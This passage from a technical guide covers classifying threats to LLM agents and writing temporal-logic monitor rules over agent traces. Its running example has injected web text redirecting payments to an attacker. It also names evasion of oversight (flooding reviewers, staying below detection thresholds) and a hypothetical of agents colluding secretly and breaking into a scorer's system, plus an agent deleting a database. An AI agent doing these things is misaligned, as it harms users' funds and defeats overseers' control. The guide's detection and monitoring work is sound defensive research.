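| Trust boundary violations | T6 Identity spoofing and trust exploitation | Pretends to be a trusted agent or user | Spoofing |
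| Trust boundary violations | T7 Human-agent trust manipulation | Misleads a person through the agent's output | Spoofing |
| Governance circumvention | T8 Oversight saturation | Floods reviewers with alerts and requests | Denial of service |
| Governance circumvention | T9 Governance evasion and obfuscation | Hides who did what, or stays below detection thresholds | Repudiation |

"Temporal persistence" refers to how long false information lasts in memory, not to the order of an agent's actions. T4 comes closer to describing order, since it includes sequences of harmless operations with an unauthorised result, but it doesn't specify which sequences.

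ATFAA is more consistent than the OWASP list because nearly every entry describes an act by an attacker. T8 and T9 are also useful additions. For example, an attacker who sends the planner's user fifty approval requests a day is carrying out T8. In the OWASP list, this attack would probably fall under ASI09, along with ordinary deception.

The evidence behind it is thinner. Narajala and Narayan acknowledge that they relied mainly on theory, published research and expert opinion rather than on attacks against live systems. Their risk ratings are also inconsistent. They define three levels of likelihood, from low to high, but rate T7 "very high", and they rate how hard T1 is to detect as "severe", a word from their scale for impact. These are small slips, but an organisation should check the ratings before using them to set priorities.

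### Microsoft's failure modes and Agent-SafetyBench

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find their faults, published a taxonomy of agent failure modes in April 2025. The team started from failures it had found in agents, then consulted colleagues and outside practitioners. It sorts failures by whether they concern security or safety, and by whether they are new to agents or already known from other AI systems. For example, impersonation of an agent is a new security failure, and misinterpretation of instructions is a known safety failure.

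The split between security and safety covers failures that don't require an attacker. But run E could fit either category. It's a security failure if the analyst focuses on the attacker who bypassed the human check, and a safety failure if they focus on a user who couldn't tell what they were consenting to.

Some of these taxonomies draw on earlier ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Sotiropoulos and colleagues note that Microsoft's taxonomy refers to an earlier OWASP list of agent threats, and Narajala and Narayan drew on that list and on MAESTRO. If memory poisoning appears in all of them, this is partly because the later authors had read the earlier work.

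Agent-SafetyBench, which Zhang and colleagues published in December 2024, has a different purpose. It is a set of 2,000 test cases for agents, so its categories have to describe things that a tester can observe. It classifies harm and behaviour separately. The eight categories of harm are leaked data, lost property, physical harm, breaches of law or ethics, unavailable systems, harmful or vulnerable code, the production of unsafe information and the spread of unsafe information. The ten failure modes describe what the agent did wrong:

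- it produced harmful content without using a tool;
- it called a tool although necessary information was missing;
- it called a tool before it had obtained the information it needed;
- it ignored a constraint it knew about;
- it ignored a risk that nobody had spelled out;
- it gave a tool the wrong inputs;
- it used a tool that it knew to be unsafe;
- it failed to use a tool that safety required;
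- it trusted a tool's result without checking it;
- it chose an unsafe option from several that a tool returned.

Unlike most of these categories, calling a tool before obtaining the necessary information is a fault in the order of steps. Most of the other failure modes also translate easily into events in a trace. An analyst can learn little about attackers from the list, but Zhang and colleagues didn't intend it for that purpose.

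### A label with four parts

Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and concluded that any single way of sorting threats hides part of the picture. In September 2026 they proposed a label with four parts:

T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩

- S is the surface, the part of the system that the threat affects, such as memory, reasoning or tools.
- B is the boundary through which the threat enters or spreads, such as the one between two agents.
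- P is the security property that the threat violates, such as confidentiality or the integrity of the agent's goal.
- A is the architecture in which researchers have tested the threat, such as a single agent or a hierarchy of agents.

Each part can have several values. A reasonable label for run D would be:

- S = {reasoning and planning, action and tools}
- B = {agent–environment, agent–agent}
- P = {goal integrity, action and authorisation integrity}
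- A = {single agent, multi-agent of unclear structure}

The values for A come from the instruction hijacking row in Baek and colleagues' table of 32 threat families. The planner is hierarchical, and that row lists no test on a hierarchical architecture. They warn that when a row omits an architecture, the threat could still arise in it, so the operator has reason to run such a test.

The label records the entry point, the affected part and the violated property separately, which solves the problem of mixed categories. It also distinguishes attacks that a taxonomy based on boundaries alone would treat as the same. For example, Baek and colleagues compare two attacks that both cross the boundary between agents, but one changes the agents' answers and the other extracts private data.

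But Baek and colleagues state that the label does not encode temporal order or causal sequence. Runs B and D therefore get the same label, although only one of them has an approval before a transfer to someone else. The label records neither the approval nor its position. Baek and colleagues list as an open question whether rules about an agent's whole course of action could detect harmful behaviour before an irreversible step, even when each individual action looks harmless.

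### Runs B to E under two taxonomies

The table classifies the planner's four faulty runs under ATFAA and under OWASP's list, using the evidence rules of Kumar and colleagues for the latter. These classifications assume that the attacker's account number came from a planted web page.

| Run | OWASP | ATFAA |
|---|---|---|
| B: no approval, attacker paid | ASI01, ASI08, and ASI02 or ASI03 | T1, T4 |
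| C: broker paid twice on one approval | ASI02 | None, unless an attacker caused the repeat |
| D: broker approved, attacker paid | ASI01, ASI08, and ASI02 or ASI03 | T1, T4 |
| E: user misled into approving the attacker | ASI01, ASI08, ASI09 | T1, T7 |

The two taxonomies differ most clearly on run C, in which the transaction agent repeated a payment after an ordinary network fault and the user lost $1,000. The run falls under ASI02 because the agent used a permitted tool unsafely. It has no category in ATFAA, which describes T4 as something that attackers manipulate an agent into doing.

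For runs B and D, an analyst has to decide what counts as a privilege. The transaction agent's credential allowed both transfers, which suggests ASI02. If the user's approval is part of the agent's authority, the agent exceeded that authority and ASI03 is the better code. Both readings are reasonable, so competent analysts could code the same run differently. The question doesn't arise under ATFAA, because T4 covers breaches of both permissions and operational limits.

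The codes also depend on facts that the trace doesn't contain. If the attacker's number had come from a malicious agent in the registry, ASI04 would apply too, although the planner's log would look much the same. ASI07 is harder to assign because its definitions differ. Kumar and colleagues apply it only when someone forges, intercepts, replays or alters a message in transit, which never happened in the planner. Sotiropoulos's definition also mentions messages whose meaning nobody validates, and the data agent's report fits that description.

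Neither taxonomy separates run B from run D, which need different checks. The failure modes of Agent-SafetyBench do separate them. In run B, the agent ignored a known constraint, the requirement for approval. In run D, it gave the transfer tool the wrong payee. In run C, if a lost confirmation was the cause, the agent called the tool again before finding out whether the first payment had gone through. In run E, the host agent trusted the data agent's report without checking it. An analyst writing rules about traces would do well to start from categories like these, and to use OWASP's list or ATFAA to think of attacks.

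### Incidents without an attacker

Taxonomies that define every threat as an attack leave out a large share of the documented harm. Kumar and colleagues' registry has 92 records of failures without an adversary, 87 of which involved real harm. Some concern robots and other machines with no generative AI. Among the cases in which a generative system itself acted, the registry has 81 records of real harm, 34 of them without an adversary. These figures are good evidence that such failures happen and cause damage, but they can't show how often agents fail, because the registry contains only what people chose to publish, and Kumar and colleagues' employer sells security products for agents.

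The Replit incident falls under ASI10, and also under ASI02 if the agent had permission to delete the database. In Agent-SafetyBench, it is a clear case of ignoring a known constraint. ATFAA has no suitable entry because nobody manipulated the agent.

A case in which many agents act together is harder to classify. Suppose a company tests a large group of agents, each meant to work alone. The agents start to exchange messages through an unauthorised channel, and some break into an outside company's system to find out how the test is scored. Nobody planted any text or told them to do this.

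ASI10 fits, and Sotiropoulos's definition of it includes agents that collude. ASI07 covers insecure communication, so it does not fit, even though the agents exchange messages. Encrypting and authenticating their channel would make no difference, because the agents are not supposed to communicate at all.

Under ATFAA, an analyst could treat the agents as the attackers and the outside company as the victim. This would describe the break-in but not how agents with an assigned task came to attack anyone, because the framework's threats are things that someone does to an agent. Baek and colleagues have a category for collusion between agents, but they include misaligned behaviour only where an attacker induced it, someone deliberately implanted it, or it is exploitable as a security failure. Whether this case qualifies depends on how broadly one reads "exploitable".

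An analyst of the planner should therefore classify what the agents do first, and ask who or what caused it afterwards.

### Choosing a taxonomy

The best classification depends on the task. OWASP's list is a good first checklist and gives a team names that other people will recognise. ATFAA suits a company that already reviews its systems with STRIDE and is mainly worried about attackers. Microsoft's taxonomy is better for a review that must include safety failures, and Agent-SafetyBench for tests and for drafting rules. The four-part label is most useful for comparing research and finding untested combinations. It is often worth using two of these together, provided that one describes attacks and the other describes behaviour.

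No single framework covers every threat to agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 such threats. The material from OWASP's agentic initiative scored highest, giving at least moderate guidance on 65.3% of the threats, while ATFAA with its accompanying defences reached 62.2%. OWASP's material therefore gave little or no guidance on about a third of the threats, and it gave direct, specific guidance on only 14.5%. The percentages depend on how the study divided up the threats, so the small gap between OWASP and ATFAA is no reason to prefer one over the other.

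The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises the OWASP top ten lists for covering only the most prominent risks, giving little detail on how attacks appear in practice and being hard to turn into controls. Cisco was promoting its own framework, but the last criticism fits runs B and D, where the same codes would lead to two different checks.

The ranking in such a list also depends on expert judgement. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared OWASP's separate list for language-model applications with 6,639 incidents and found only weak agreement between the experts' order and the order in the data. Incident databases have their own biases, so this doesn't prove the experts wrong, but a risk ranked tenth may deserve as much attention as the one ranked first.

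### Signs of a poor classification

Analysts can test a taxonomy on their own system by classifying twenty or thirty incidents and runs, including some that caused no harm. If most cases receive several labels, the categories overlap. Overlap is acceptable in a checklist, but analysts should avoid counting the labels or treating them as separate risks. If cases that need different defences always receive the same label, the categories are too broad.

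Cases that fit no category are just as informative, as long as the analyst records them as uncovered instead of forcing them into the nearest one. Kumar and colleagues marked 36 of their records as outside the scope of OWASP's list, most of them failures of perception or planning in systems without generative AI. If they had given these records a loosely fitting code, the list would have seemed to cover everything.

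Finally, two people should classify the same cases without seeing each other's answers. Kumar and colleagues instead had one person make or settle the initial labels and a second check all 487 records with those labels in view, so they rightly don't report an agreement figure. Such checking catches mistakes, but it doesn't show whether a newcomer would reach the same answer from the written rules.

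The usual measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses the label. Suppose two analysts decide whether ASI09 applies to each of 100 incidents. Both say yes to 5 and no to 85, and each says yes to 5 that the other rejects. They agree on 90% of the cases, but since each says yes only 10% of the time, they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% by chance. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. When cases can have several labels, the analysts should calculate kappa separately for each label.

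A low value usually means a rule needs rewriting. The registry's rule for ASI09 requires a person to rely on the agent's output and take "the consequential action". In run E, the user approved the payment but the transaction agent sent it, so one analyst might apply the code and another might not. Adding a sentence saying that approval counts as a consequential action would remove the ambiguity.

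## Temporal logic for agent behaviour

A taxonomy gives unapproved transfers a name, but a program needs an exact rule about the order of events to find them in logs. Ordinary logic uses "and", "or" and "not" to combine facts about a single moment. Temporal logic adds operators such as "always" and "eventually". Philosophers had already studied temporal logics when Pnueli adapted one to computer programs in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977).

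At the time, most definitions of a correct program assumed that it computes a result from its input and then stops. An operating system, however, should keep running and respond to requests as they arrive. Pnueli therefore focused on two kinds of requirement. An invariance is a condition that holds throughout every run, and an eventuality is a guarantee that whenever one situation arises, another will follow. He avoided writing explicit times into the formulas because he thought they might obscure which properties of time matter. Two operators, G for "always" and F for "eventually", were enough to express both requirements. For example, G(request → F grant) means that the system eventually grants every request.

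Agents also need rules about the steps they take during a run, because a correct final answer doesn't show that those steps were acceptable. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) gives an example in which two runs of a coding agent end with the same correct answer, but the agent looked at the code in only one of them.

### Traces and operators

An atomic proposition is a yes-or-no fact about one moment, such as "the planner makes a transfer now". Formally, a trace is a sequence of sets of atomic propositions, and each set contains the propositions that are true at that position. If we leave out the payees, run A becomes:

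{`request`}, {`read_web`}, {`risk_done`}, {`approve`}, {`transfer`}

Each set has one member because the planner's log records one event at a time. A more detailed log might have {`transfer`, `over_limit`} at a position where a transfer exceeded a spending limit. Any proposition missing from a set is false at that position.

Formulas combine propositions with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then). The formula p → q is false only when p is true and q is false. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds the first four operators in the table below, and past-time LTL adds the other three. In the table, φ and ψ (psi) stand for any formulas.

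| Formula | Name | True at position i if |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | φ is true at position i + 1 |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true at i or at some later position |
| G φ | always | φ is true at i and at every later position |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at some position j ≥ i, and φ is true at every position from i to j − 1 |
| Y φ | yesterday | there is a position i − 1, and φ is true there |
| O φ | once | φ is true at i or at some earlier position |
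| φ S ψ | since | ψ is true at some position j ≤ i, and φ is true at every position from j + 1 to i |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 1. Run A satisfies `X read_web`, `F transfer` and `¬transfer U approve`, because all three are true at position 1. At position 5, `Y approve` and `O risk_done` are true.

The operator S is easy to get wrong. In run A, ¬transfer S approve is true at position 4 but false at position 5, because the requirement of no transfer since the approval includes the present position, where the transfer happens. Benedetti and Cimatti, in *Bounded Model Checking for Past LTL*, avoid this problem by combining S with Y. They write "grants are issued only upon requests" as:

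G(grant → Y(¬grant S request))

At each grant, the formula inside Y must hold at the previous position, which means that a request had occurred by then and no grant had followed it. One request therefore allows at most one grant, and the same pattern could limit the planner to one transfer per approval.

Past operators make formulas shorter, but they don't add any new requirements to the ones that LTL can express. Kupferman and Pnueli (1995), in *Once and For All*, describe this as long known. With future operators alone, the rule about grants becomes:

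(request R ¬grant) ∧ G(grant → (request ∨ X(request R ¬grant)))

Here R is the "release" operator, and request R ¬grant means that no grant happens unless a request came earlier. The longer formula is harder to read and check by eye. According to Benedetti and Cimatti, every known method of removing past operators can make a formula grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

Pnueli left out past operators because he found future operators adequate for his purposes. Past operators are more useful for agents, since the decision to allow a transfer can depend only on what has already happened.

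### The approval rule on runs A to D

The simplest version of the planner's approval rule is:

G(transfer → O approve)

This means that at every position, if there is a transfer, there must have been an approval at that position or earlier. To evaluate it, we work from the inside out. At each position, we check whether `transfer` is true and whether `approve` has been true so far, and then combine the two answers. The formula with G is true if the result is true at every position. For run B:

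| Position | Event | transfer | O approve | transfer → O approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `request` | false | false | true |
| 2 | `read_web` | false | false | true |
| 3 | `risk_done` | false | false | true |
| 4 | `transfer` | true | false | **false** |

Run B breaks the rule at its fourth event. Run A passes because the approval comes fourth and the transfer fifth, so O approve is true at the transfer. Run C has a second transfer at its sixth event, but it also passes because the approval at the fourth event still counts.

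Run D also passes. Without payees, it is the same trace as run A, so no formula over these five propositions could distinguish them.

Without the G at the front, the formula would apply only at position 1, where the event is a request, and all four runs would pass. The rule also doesn't require the planner to ever make a transfer, so a planner that reads the request and then does nothing satisfies it.

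### When the trace ends

Standard LTL describes infinite traces, which suits an operating system but not the handling of a single investment request, which ends. One solution is to treat a finished program as repeating its last state forever. De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* instead studies LTLf, a version of LTL for traces that end. LTLf has the same syntax as LTL, but G and F cover positions only up to the last one, and X φ is false there because there is no next position.

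The approval rule works as before, since it depends only on the past. Other formulas change their meaning, sometimes badly. On an infinite trace, G F p means that p is true infinitely often. On a finite trace, it means only that p is true at the last position, because F p must hold there too and no later position exists. Suppose an operator uses G F heartbeat to require that an agent keep signalling that it is working. A log whose only heartbeat is its last event would pass, while a log with a thousand heartbeats followed by a transfer would fail.

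The future-only rule about grants also gives the wrong result for a run with one request followed by one grant. The grant is the last event, so the part of the formula that begins with X is false and the run fails. The version with past operators correctly passes it. An analyst who copies a formula written for infinite traces should therefore test it on a few short logs first.

"Eventually" also causes a problem while a run is still going. Suppose the planner also logs a `report` event when it tells the user the outcome, and the rule is G(request → F report). The log so far contains `request`, `read_web` and `risk_done`. If the run is over, the planner has broken the rule, but the same three events don't break it if the run is still going, because the report may yet come.

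Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, deal with this by using four verdicts for a partial trace:

- permanently satisfied: every way of continuing the trace satisfies the formula;
- permanently violated: every way of continuing it breaks the formula;
- currently satisfied: the formula is true if the trace stops here, but a continuation could break it;
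- currently violated: the formula is false if the trace stops here, but a continuation could satisfy it.

After the planner's first three events, the rule about reports is currently violated. Once the report arrives, the rule is only currently satisfied, because a new request would bring a new obligation. The approval rule is permanently violated at the fourth event in run B. In run A, it is permanently satisfied as soon as the user approves, because O approve then stays true whatever happens next. This is also why the rule misses the second transfer in run C.

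The current verdict becomes final when a session ends, so the log needs an explicit record of the ending. Without that record, a log cut off by a server crash after three events looks the same as the log of a planner that stopped without reporting to the user.

LTLf is a natural default for agents that handle one task at a time. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, adopts it for judging agents' plans because a plan is a finite sequence of actions. However, there are rules LTLf cannot express, for example that every second event must be a log entry when the events in between may also be log entries. De Giacomo and Vardi add regular expressions so that such rules can be expressed, without raising the worst-case complexity class.

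### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, while a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985) made this distinction precise in *Defining Liveness* by asking what a finite part of a run can prove. They treat a property P as the set of infinite traces that satisfy it.

P is a safety property if every trace that breaks it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy P:

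∀σ ∉ P ∃i ∀β: σ[1..i] β ∉ P

Here σ[1..i] is the first i positions of σ, and β (beta) is any infinite continuation. The approval rule is a safety property. The first four events of run B prove the breach, and an approval at the fifth event would come too late.

P is a liveness property if every finite trace α (alpha) has some continuation that satisfies P:

∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P

G(request → F report) is a liveness property. The planner could still send the report however long the user has waited, so an unfinished run can't prove that the property was violated.

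A specification normally needs both safety and liveness properties. A planner that never does anything would satisfy the safety properties, and one that steals the money and then reports the theft would still satisfy the rule about reports.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the "until" formula ¬transfer U approve combines "no transfer happens before an approval" (safety) with "an approval eventually happens" (liveness). If the user declines the investment and no money moves, the run breaks this formula because the approval never comes, but it satisfies G(transfer → O approve), as it should. An analyst might still choose the "until" formula because it sounds like "no transfer until the user approves".

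The distinction also determines what a monitor can do. It can block the transfer in run B because the breach becomes certain at an identifiable step, but it can't enforce "eventually" by blocking an action, since the agent doesn't fail at any particular step. Elkoussy and Perez have a similar rule for a research agent, G(search → F cite), which requires a citation after every search, and they check rules of this kind after the run ends. Alternatively, the rule can set a deadline. "Report within one hour" is a safety property because nothing can repair the breach once an hour has passed without a report.

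Writers on AI agents don't always use "safety" and "liveness" strictly. Dantas and colleagues, for example, use "safety property" for any temporal formula that a plan should satisfy, including those that Alpern and Schneider would classify as liveness properties.

### Runs that could have happened

A linear temporal logic (LTL) formula describes a single run, and a system satisfies the formula if every possible run does. Computation tree logic (CTL) describes the choices available at each point in a run.

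CTL has two path quantifiers. A means "on every path from here", and E means "on at least one path from here". In CTL, each temporal operator comes directly after one of them:

- AG p: p is true in every state that the system can reach from here;
- AF p: whatever the system does, p eventually becomes true;
- EF p: the system can reach a state where p is true;
- EG p: there is a path on which p stays true for ever.

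The approval rule becomes ¬E(¬approve U transfer), meaning that there is no path on which a transfer happens without an earlier approval.

Many requirements have the same meaning in both logics. For example, the CTL formula AG(p → AF q) holds for exactly the same systems as the LTL formula G(p → F q). If every run satisfies the LTL formula, then q must occur on every path from a reachable state where p is true, because any such path, joined to the path that led to the state, is a run of the system. AF q therefore holds in that state. Conversely, if the CTL formula holds, then AF q holds at every position in a run where p is true. The rest of the run is one of the paths from that position, so q must occur on it.

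By contrast, AG EF q has no LTL equivalent. It means that wherever the system goes, it always remains possible to reach q. An operator might want AG EF stopped, so that there is always some way to stop the agent. To see why LTL can't express this, compare two systems, where arrows show the possible next states:

```
System 1:   working → working
            working → stopped
            stopped → stopped

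System 2:   working → working
```

System 1 satisfies AG EF stopped because the agent can always move to `stopped`, while System 2 fails it because it has no such move. Suppose some LTL formula had the same meaning as AG EF stopped. Every run of System 1 would then satisfy that formula, including the run that stays in `working` forever. That run is also the only run of System 2, so System 2 would satisfy the formula too. But System 2 fails AG EF stopped, so no such formula exists.

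For the same reason, an analyst can't check AG EF stopped from logs alone. A log of an agent that worked without interruption is the same whether or not someone could have stopped it. The analyst needs a model of the system that includes the choices nobody took. Even then, the formula guarantees only that a way to stop the agent exists, not that anyone will use it. System 1 can run forever and still satisfy the formula.

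CTL is not strictly more expressive than LTL, because it has no equivalent of the LTL formula F G p, which means that p is true from some point on.

### Payees, amounts and deadlines

All the logics above use propositions that are either true or false. If the planner had a fixed list of two payees, an analyst could create a separate proposition for each, such as `transfer_broker` and `transfer_attacker`, but it has no such list.

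Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds variables for data values and limits on time. Each position in the trace now has a timestamp and a set of facts, such as `delete(report.txt)`. A rule that every deletion needs an approval for the same file within the previous 24 hours is:

G ∀x (delete(x) → O[0,24h] approve(x))

The quantifier ∀x means "for every value x". The operator O[0,24h] φ is true at a position if φ was true there or at an earlier position no more than 24 hours before. Suppose the user approves the deletion of `report.txt` at 9:00 on Monday. If the agent deletes that file at 10:00 on Tuesday, it breaks the rule because 25 hours have passed. If it deletes `notes.txt` at 9:05 on Monday, it also breaks the rule, because the approval was for another file. Run D would break a rule that matched payees in the same way. An event can also include several values. For example, `transfer(p,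 m)` could record the payee p and the amount m, and a formula could require m to be at most $1,000.

Designers can handle some of these rules without a first-order logic. Xiao and colleagues use a program to check conditions at each event, such as whether an argument equals a stored value or a count exceeds a limit. The formula then uses only the yes-or-no results. This makes the formula easier to check but moves part of the rule into code, and a mistake in that code would not be visible in the formula.

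MFOTL still depends on a complete log. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied five approval rules to recorded agent runs, including runs from AgentDojo, a test suite for prompt injection. AgentDojo's logs contain no approval events, so the condition "approved earlier" was always false, and a rule such as "no payment without approval" flagged every payment. On runs by the model GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. In the banking tasks, where most legitimate work involves payments, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. The recorded runs also lack timestamps, so a monitor could not have checked a 24-hour limit.

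### Choosing a logic

Barke and Murali argue that the choice of logic should depend more on which tools can check the formulas and how much work the check takes than on expressive power, since plain English is enough to convey a rule.

Checking a recorded run takes much less computation than checking a design. For LTLf, a program can work backwards through the log and evaluate each part of the formula at each position. For past-time LTL, it can work forwards as events arrive and store only the previous value of each part. For the approval rule, it only has to store whether an approval has occurred.

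Checking every possible run of a design against an LTL or LTLf formula is PSPACE-complete. The memory needed grows no faster than a polynomial, but all known methods can take exponential time in the worst case. The exponential growth comes from the length of the formula, which is usually short, and not from the size of the model. Some tools first compile the formula into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads events one by one. *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo et al., 2020) shows that on finite traces, formulas with only past operators can express the same requirements as LTLf but take exponentially less work to compile. The analyst has to write the rule in past form from the start, because translating between the two forms takes a lot of computation.

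Some requirements need other logics. A limit on the probability of a loss needs a probabilistic logic such as PCTL. Barke and Murali also list the requirement that an agent's output not depend on content from an untrusted source. Testing this requires comparing two runs that differ only in that content, so they suggest HyperLTL, an extension of LTL that relates several traces to each other.

| Logic | Best suited to | Example for an agent | Cost of checking |
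|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | Services with no fixed end | The planner answers every request | Needs a model; time can grow exponentially with the formula but in proportion to the model |
| LTLf | Runs that end | The planner reports to the user before the session closes | Cheap on a log; the same worst case as LTL on a model |
| Past-time LTL | Conditions that an action must meet | No transfer without an earlier approval | Cheap on a log; memory depends on the formula, not on the length of the log |
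| CTL | What remains possible | Someone can always stop the agent | Needs a model; time grows in proportion to the model's size times the formula's length |
| MFOTL | Payees, amounts and deadlines | Each deletion follows an approval for that file within 24 hours | Needs values and timestamps in the log; memory can grow with the number of values to remember, and tools accept only some formulas |

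## Turning a named risk into a formula

The simplest approval rule, G(transfer → O approve), passes three of the planner's four faulty runs. An analyst can write a better rule by starting from a single named behaviour:

1. Pick a behaviour from a taxonomy, such as an unauthorised transfer.
2. Name the events that would show it in a trace.
3. Settle which component records each event.
4. Choose a pattern for the rule.
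5. Write the formula.
6. Test it on traces that it should allow and traces that it should forbid.

A failed test often sends the analyst back to step 2, because no formula can make up for an event that nobody recorded.

### Events and who records them

An unauthorised transfer involves two events, `approve(p)` and `transfer(p)`, and the analyst has to decide what each one means. "Transfer" could mean that the transaction agent sent a request to the bank, or that the bank confirmed the payment. The difference matters in run C, where the broker received the money twice on one approval. If the bank's first confirmation was lost, a log of confirmations contains only one transfer and the run looks correct, while a log of requests contains both. Checking requests would also flag a harmless second attempt after a request that never reached the bank, but a false alarm harms the user less than losing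 $1,000.

The code behind the approval button should record `approve(p)` and the account number shown on the screen. If the host agent's model wrote this entry, an instruction planted on a web page could make the model record an approval that the user never gave. The data agent may belong to the attacker, so no safeguard should depend on events that only the data agent reports.

Delegation can make the order of events ambiguous. Barke and Murali discuss a rule that nobody may acquire a resource twice without a release in between. Suppose an agent acquires a file and then delegates work on it to a sub-agent, which also acquires the file. The run satisfies the rule if the first agent's release is logged before the sub-agent starts, but breaks it if the release is logged after the sub-agent finishes. The analyst therefore has to define when a release happens before writing the formula.

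Each event name should stand for one fact, stated positively. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six language models write formulas. The models often invented separate propositions for opposites, such as "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful". A checker treats these as unrelated, so both could be true at once. Using one proposition and negating it with ¬ avoids the problem.

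### Four patterns

Most rules take one of a few standard forms. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett published a catalogue of these forms for software in 1999, and four of them cover most of what the planner needs.

| Pattern | Requirement | Formula | In the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | p never happens | G ¬p | No transfer exceeds $1,000 |
| Precedence | p happens only after q | G(p → O q) | No transfer comes before the risk calculation |
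| Response | q follows every p | G(p → F q) | A report follows every request |
| Bounded count | At most one p for each q | G(p → Y(¬p S q)) | Each approval is good for one transfer |

If p may occur at most once in a run, the formula is G(p → ¬Y O p), which means that no p follows an earlier p. For larger limits, a program that counts events is easier to read than a formula.

### The refined approval rule

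The bounded-count pattern gives the planner this rule:

G(transfer → Y(¬transfer S approve))

To check a transfer, start at the position just before it and go backwards. The rule holds if we reach an approval before we reach another transfer. In run C, the position before the second transfer is the first transfer, so the run fails at its sixth event. Run D still passes because the formula ignores payees. The next version requires, for every payee p:

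G(transfer(p) → Y(¬transfer(p) S approve(p)))

In run D, the user approved the broker, but the money went to the attacker. When p is the attacker's account, the trace has a transfer to p but no approval of p, so the run fails at its fifth event.

These tests show only that the formula rejects bad runs, so the table adds two legitimate traces that it must accept. In each, the user approves two payments before either goes out.

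| Trace | Acceptable? | Any earlier approval | One transfer per approval | One transfer per approval, same payee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Run B | No | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Run C | No | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Run D | No | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Run E | No | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Approve X, approve Y, pay X, pay Y | Yes | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Approve X, approve X, pay X, pay X | Yes | Pass | Fail | Fail |

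The rule with payees wrongly rejects the last trace because approvals for the same payee don't add up. To fix this, the approval code can give each approval a number n that it never reuses, and the transaction agent can attach that number to the payment. The rule then becomes, for every p and n:

G(transfer(p, n) → Y(¬transfer(p, n) S approve(p, n)))

This is the logical form of the bank's confirmation token, which works for one payee and one payment.

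### Run E and the source of the account number

Run E passes every version. Its trace differs from run A's only in one account number, so a formula can't separate the two runs unless it names a particular account or we add another event to the log.

One idea is to record where each account number came from and to forbid payments to numbers found on the web. But the planner finds its brokers on the web, so this would also forbid run A. A better rule requires a second source. Let `confirmed(p)` mean that a directory of brokers, which the operator trusts and the attacker can't edit, contains the account p. The rule is then, for every p:

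G(transfer(p) → O confirmed(p))

Run E fails because the directory doesn't contain the attacker's account. Run A also fails until the planner adds the lookup. The original run A should fail, because nothing in it showed that the broker's number was genuine.

The choice of source matters. Elkoussy and Perez's "grounding" rule requires every name, file path or number in an agent's answer to appear in some tool's output. They use it to catch made-up answers. Applied to payees, it would pass run E, because the attacker's number appears in the text of the planted page, which is a tool's output. Barke and Murali list a stricter rule, under which no tool call may use arguments derived from untrusted data unless the agent has called a validation tool first. This rule is easy to check for an account number, which has to arrive unchanged, but much harder to check when the untrusted text influences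 a judgement, such as which broker to recommend.

### OWASP's categories as formulas

An OWASP category covers many behaviours, so no single formula can represent it. The table gives one checkable rule for each category and an example of behaviour it would miss. The formulas apply to all values of the variables in brackets.

| Category | Rule | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | The agent writes only to recipients that the user named | G(send(r) → O named(r)) | Harm done through a named recipient |
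| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Each approval is good for one transfer to that payee | G(transfer(p) → Y(¬transfer(p) S approve(p))) | Misuse of tools that have no rule |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Agent b uses privilege c for agent a only while a holds c too | G(use(b, c, a) → (¬revoke(a, c) S grant(a, c))) | Influence that isn't an explicit request |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent loads only tool versions that passed a check | G(load(v) → O verified(v)) | A malicious tool that passes the check |
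| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Code runs only in a sandbox, an isolated environment | G(run → sandboxed) | Code that escapes from the sandbox |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | The agent uses a memory entry only if a trusted source wrote it last | G(recall(m) → (¬write_untrusted(m) S write_trusted(m))) | A trusted source that is wrong |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An agent accepts each numbered message once, after the named sender sent it | G(accept(m) → Y(¬accept(m) S send(m))) | A genuine message with false content |
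| ASI08 Cascading Failures | Nobody uses the output of an agent that failed a check until someone clears it | G(use_output(a) → ¬(¬clear(a) S fail(a))) | A fault that no check detects |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | No rule for misplaced trust; the user can at least see the account's source before approving | G(approve(p) → O shown(p)) | A user who sees the source and is still misled |
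| ASI10 Rogue Agents | No rule for a change of purpose; the agent can at least be limited to listed actions | G(action → listed) | Harmful use of a listed action |

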